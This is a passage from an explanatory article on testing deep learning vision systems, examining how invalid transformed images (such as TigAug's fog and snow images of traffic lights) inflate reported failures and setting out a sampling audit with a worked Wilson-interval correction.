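$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \mathrm{obj}_{\mathrm{DeepXplore}}(x) + \lambda\,p(x),$$

where *p*(*x*) is the autoencoder's estimate of how probable the image is and λ sets its weight. The new version matched or exceeded the original's coverage on valid tests for all eight networks. It also produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. But the same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so people might not see the same improvement.

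### Traffic lights that people cannot see

The clearest example from driving is *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests traffic light detectors by applying 12 transformations to street photographs from two collections. Some transformations add rain, snow, fog or lens flare, others imitate camera faults such as motion blur, and the rest recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the traffic lights. For weather and camera effects, the metamorphic relation requires a detector to find the same lights in the same state as in the original photograph. For changes to the lights, the expected output changes to match.

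The detection scores of four detectors fell by 39.8% on average. Fog caused the largest drop among the weather effects, 50.3%. Three graduate students then sorted the altered images from one collection into natural and unnatural, and on average judged 27.9% unnatural. The rate was below 10% for rain, the three camera effects and shrinking, but between 32% and 56% for each of the other seven transformations, including snow and fog.

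In a large share of the unnatural snow and fog images, even people could not recognise the traffic lights. A detector that reports no light in such an image is correct but still violates the metamorphic relation. If 40% of the foggy images had no visible light, and the detector did as well as before on the rest, it would still miss about 40% of the labelled lights. Much of the 50.3% drop may therefore come from invalid images rather than detector errors, though the fog results combine both collections and the students examined only one.

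Lu and colleagues confirm that the drop was smaller without the unnatural images, but they show this only in a chart for one detector and do not recalculate the 39.8%. They conclude that testers can use the images without manual cleaning. Their evidence supports this only for training, where including unnatural images hardly affected detection on real photographs. In testing, every image with an invisible light can add a false report.

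One study set fog and snow at level 2 of an image library's severity scale. Limits on visibility and distance in metres would have helped to avoid false failure reports caused by invalid inputs.

### Few audits of driving failures

The best counts of invalid failures come from tests of small image classifiers, mostly for digits. The input images are easy to judge because each has one correct label from a short list. Researchers have rarely audited published driving failures in the same way. DeepRoad, for example, reports thousands of inconsistencies but not how many involve a valid image and the right expected steering angle.

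Some driving studies come close to measuring how often reported failures are false. Woodlief and colleagues inspected the largest failures caused by pasted objects, and Mozumder and colleagues found that all 30 failures they inspected for one requirement were false. These checks cover particular tools and requirements, so they do not give a typical rate for the field.

Newer assessments of test generators do not fill this gap. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) object that many studies produce failures without adequately considering image quality. They compare four generators on naturalness as well as on the number of failures. But their tests also use image classifiers, and their measures are automatic, such as comparing the features of the original and altered images.

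### How to audit reported failures

An audit needs far less work than inspecting every image. The students who checked the traffic light images needed two person-months. If two people spend a minute each on 100 reported failures, they need a little over three hours in total. The following procedure combines the safeguards that the studies above used or lacked:

1. Write down the domain, the expected output and the tolerance before looking at any failures. In a simulator, repeat each failing test first to remove violations due to chance.
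2. Group neighbouring video frames, so that each stretch of road counts once.
3. Draw a random sample from the failures, not from all the generated images. If several transformations are involved, sample each one separately.
4. Ask two people whether each follow-up image lies in the domain. Give them measured values where possible, such as the visibility used to make the fog.
5. Show them the source image as well, and ask separately whether the expected output is still right. For steering, lay one image over the other to see whether the lane lines have moved.
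6. Have a third person settle disagreements, and report how many there were. Keep undecided cases as a separate group instead of discarding them.

The judges should not see the system's output, because they may look harder for a reason to dismiss the failure if the output seems reasonable. Including some tests that the system passed helps reduce this bias. It also shows whether a wrong expected output has hidden any real errors.

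Suppose a study reports 600 violations, each from a different scene, and the judges check 100 of them. They find that 18 images lie outside the domain and that another 12 have the wrong expected output, which leaves 70 confirmed failures. With *N* violations in total, *n* in the sample and *k* confirmed, the corrected count is

$$\hat N_{\text{true}} = N\,\frac{k}{n} = 600 \times \frac{70}{100} = 420.$$

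A 95% range for the share of true reports comes from Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p = k/n$ and *z* = 1.96. Here it runs from 60% to 78%, so the study should report about 420 true failures, with a range of roughly 360 to 470. It should also give the 18 and the 12 separately, because they need different repairs. Images outside the domain call for a limit on the transformation, while wrong expected outputs call for a better generator or a corrected relation.

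The range accounts only for sampling error. If the judges consistently overlook a shifted lane line, a larger sample will not correct their mistake. Testers can estimate how often judges miss such errors by including images with known errors in the sample.

A small sample can miss many false reports. Even if 30 sampled failures are all sound, up to about 10% of the rest could be false. If the tester sampled each transformation separately, they should add up the corrected counts rather than average the percentages, because the number of violations may differ widely between transformations, such as 500 for fog and 20 for rain.

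Two versions of a system need separate audits, even if they ran on the same images. In the example at the start, 49% of the reports were true before the improvement and 19% after it. A tester who applied the old 49% to the new total of about 50 reports would estimate 24 true failures, but there were fewer than 10.
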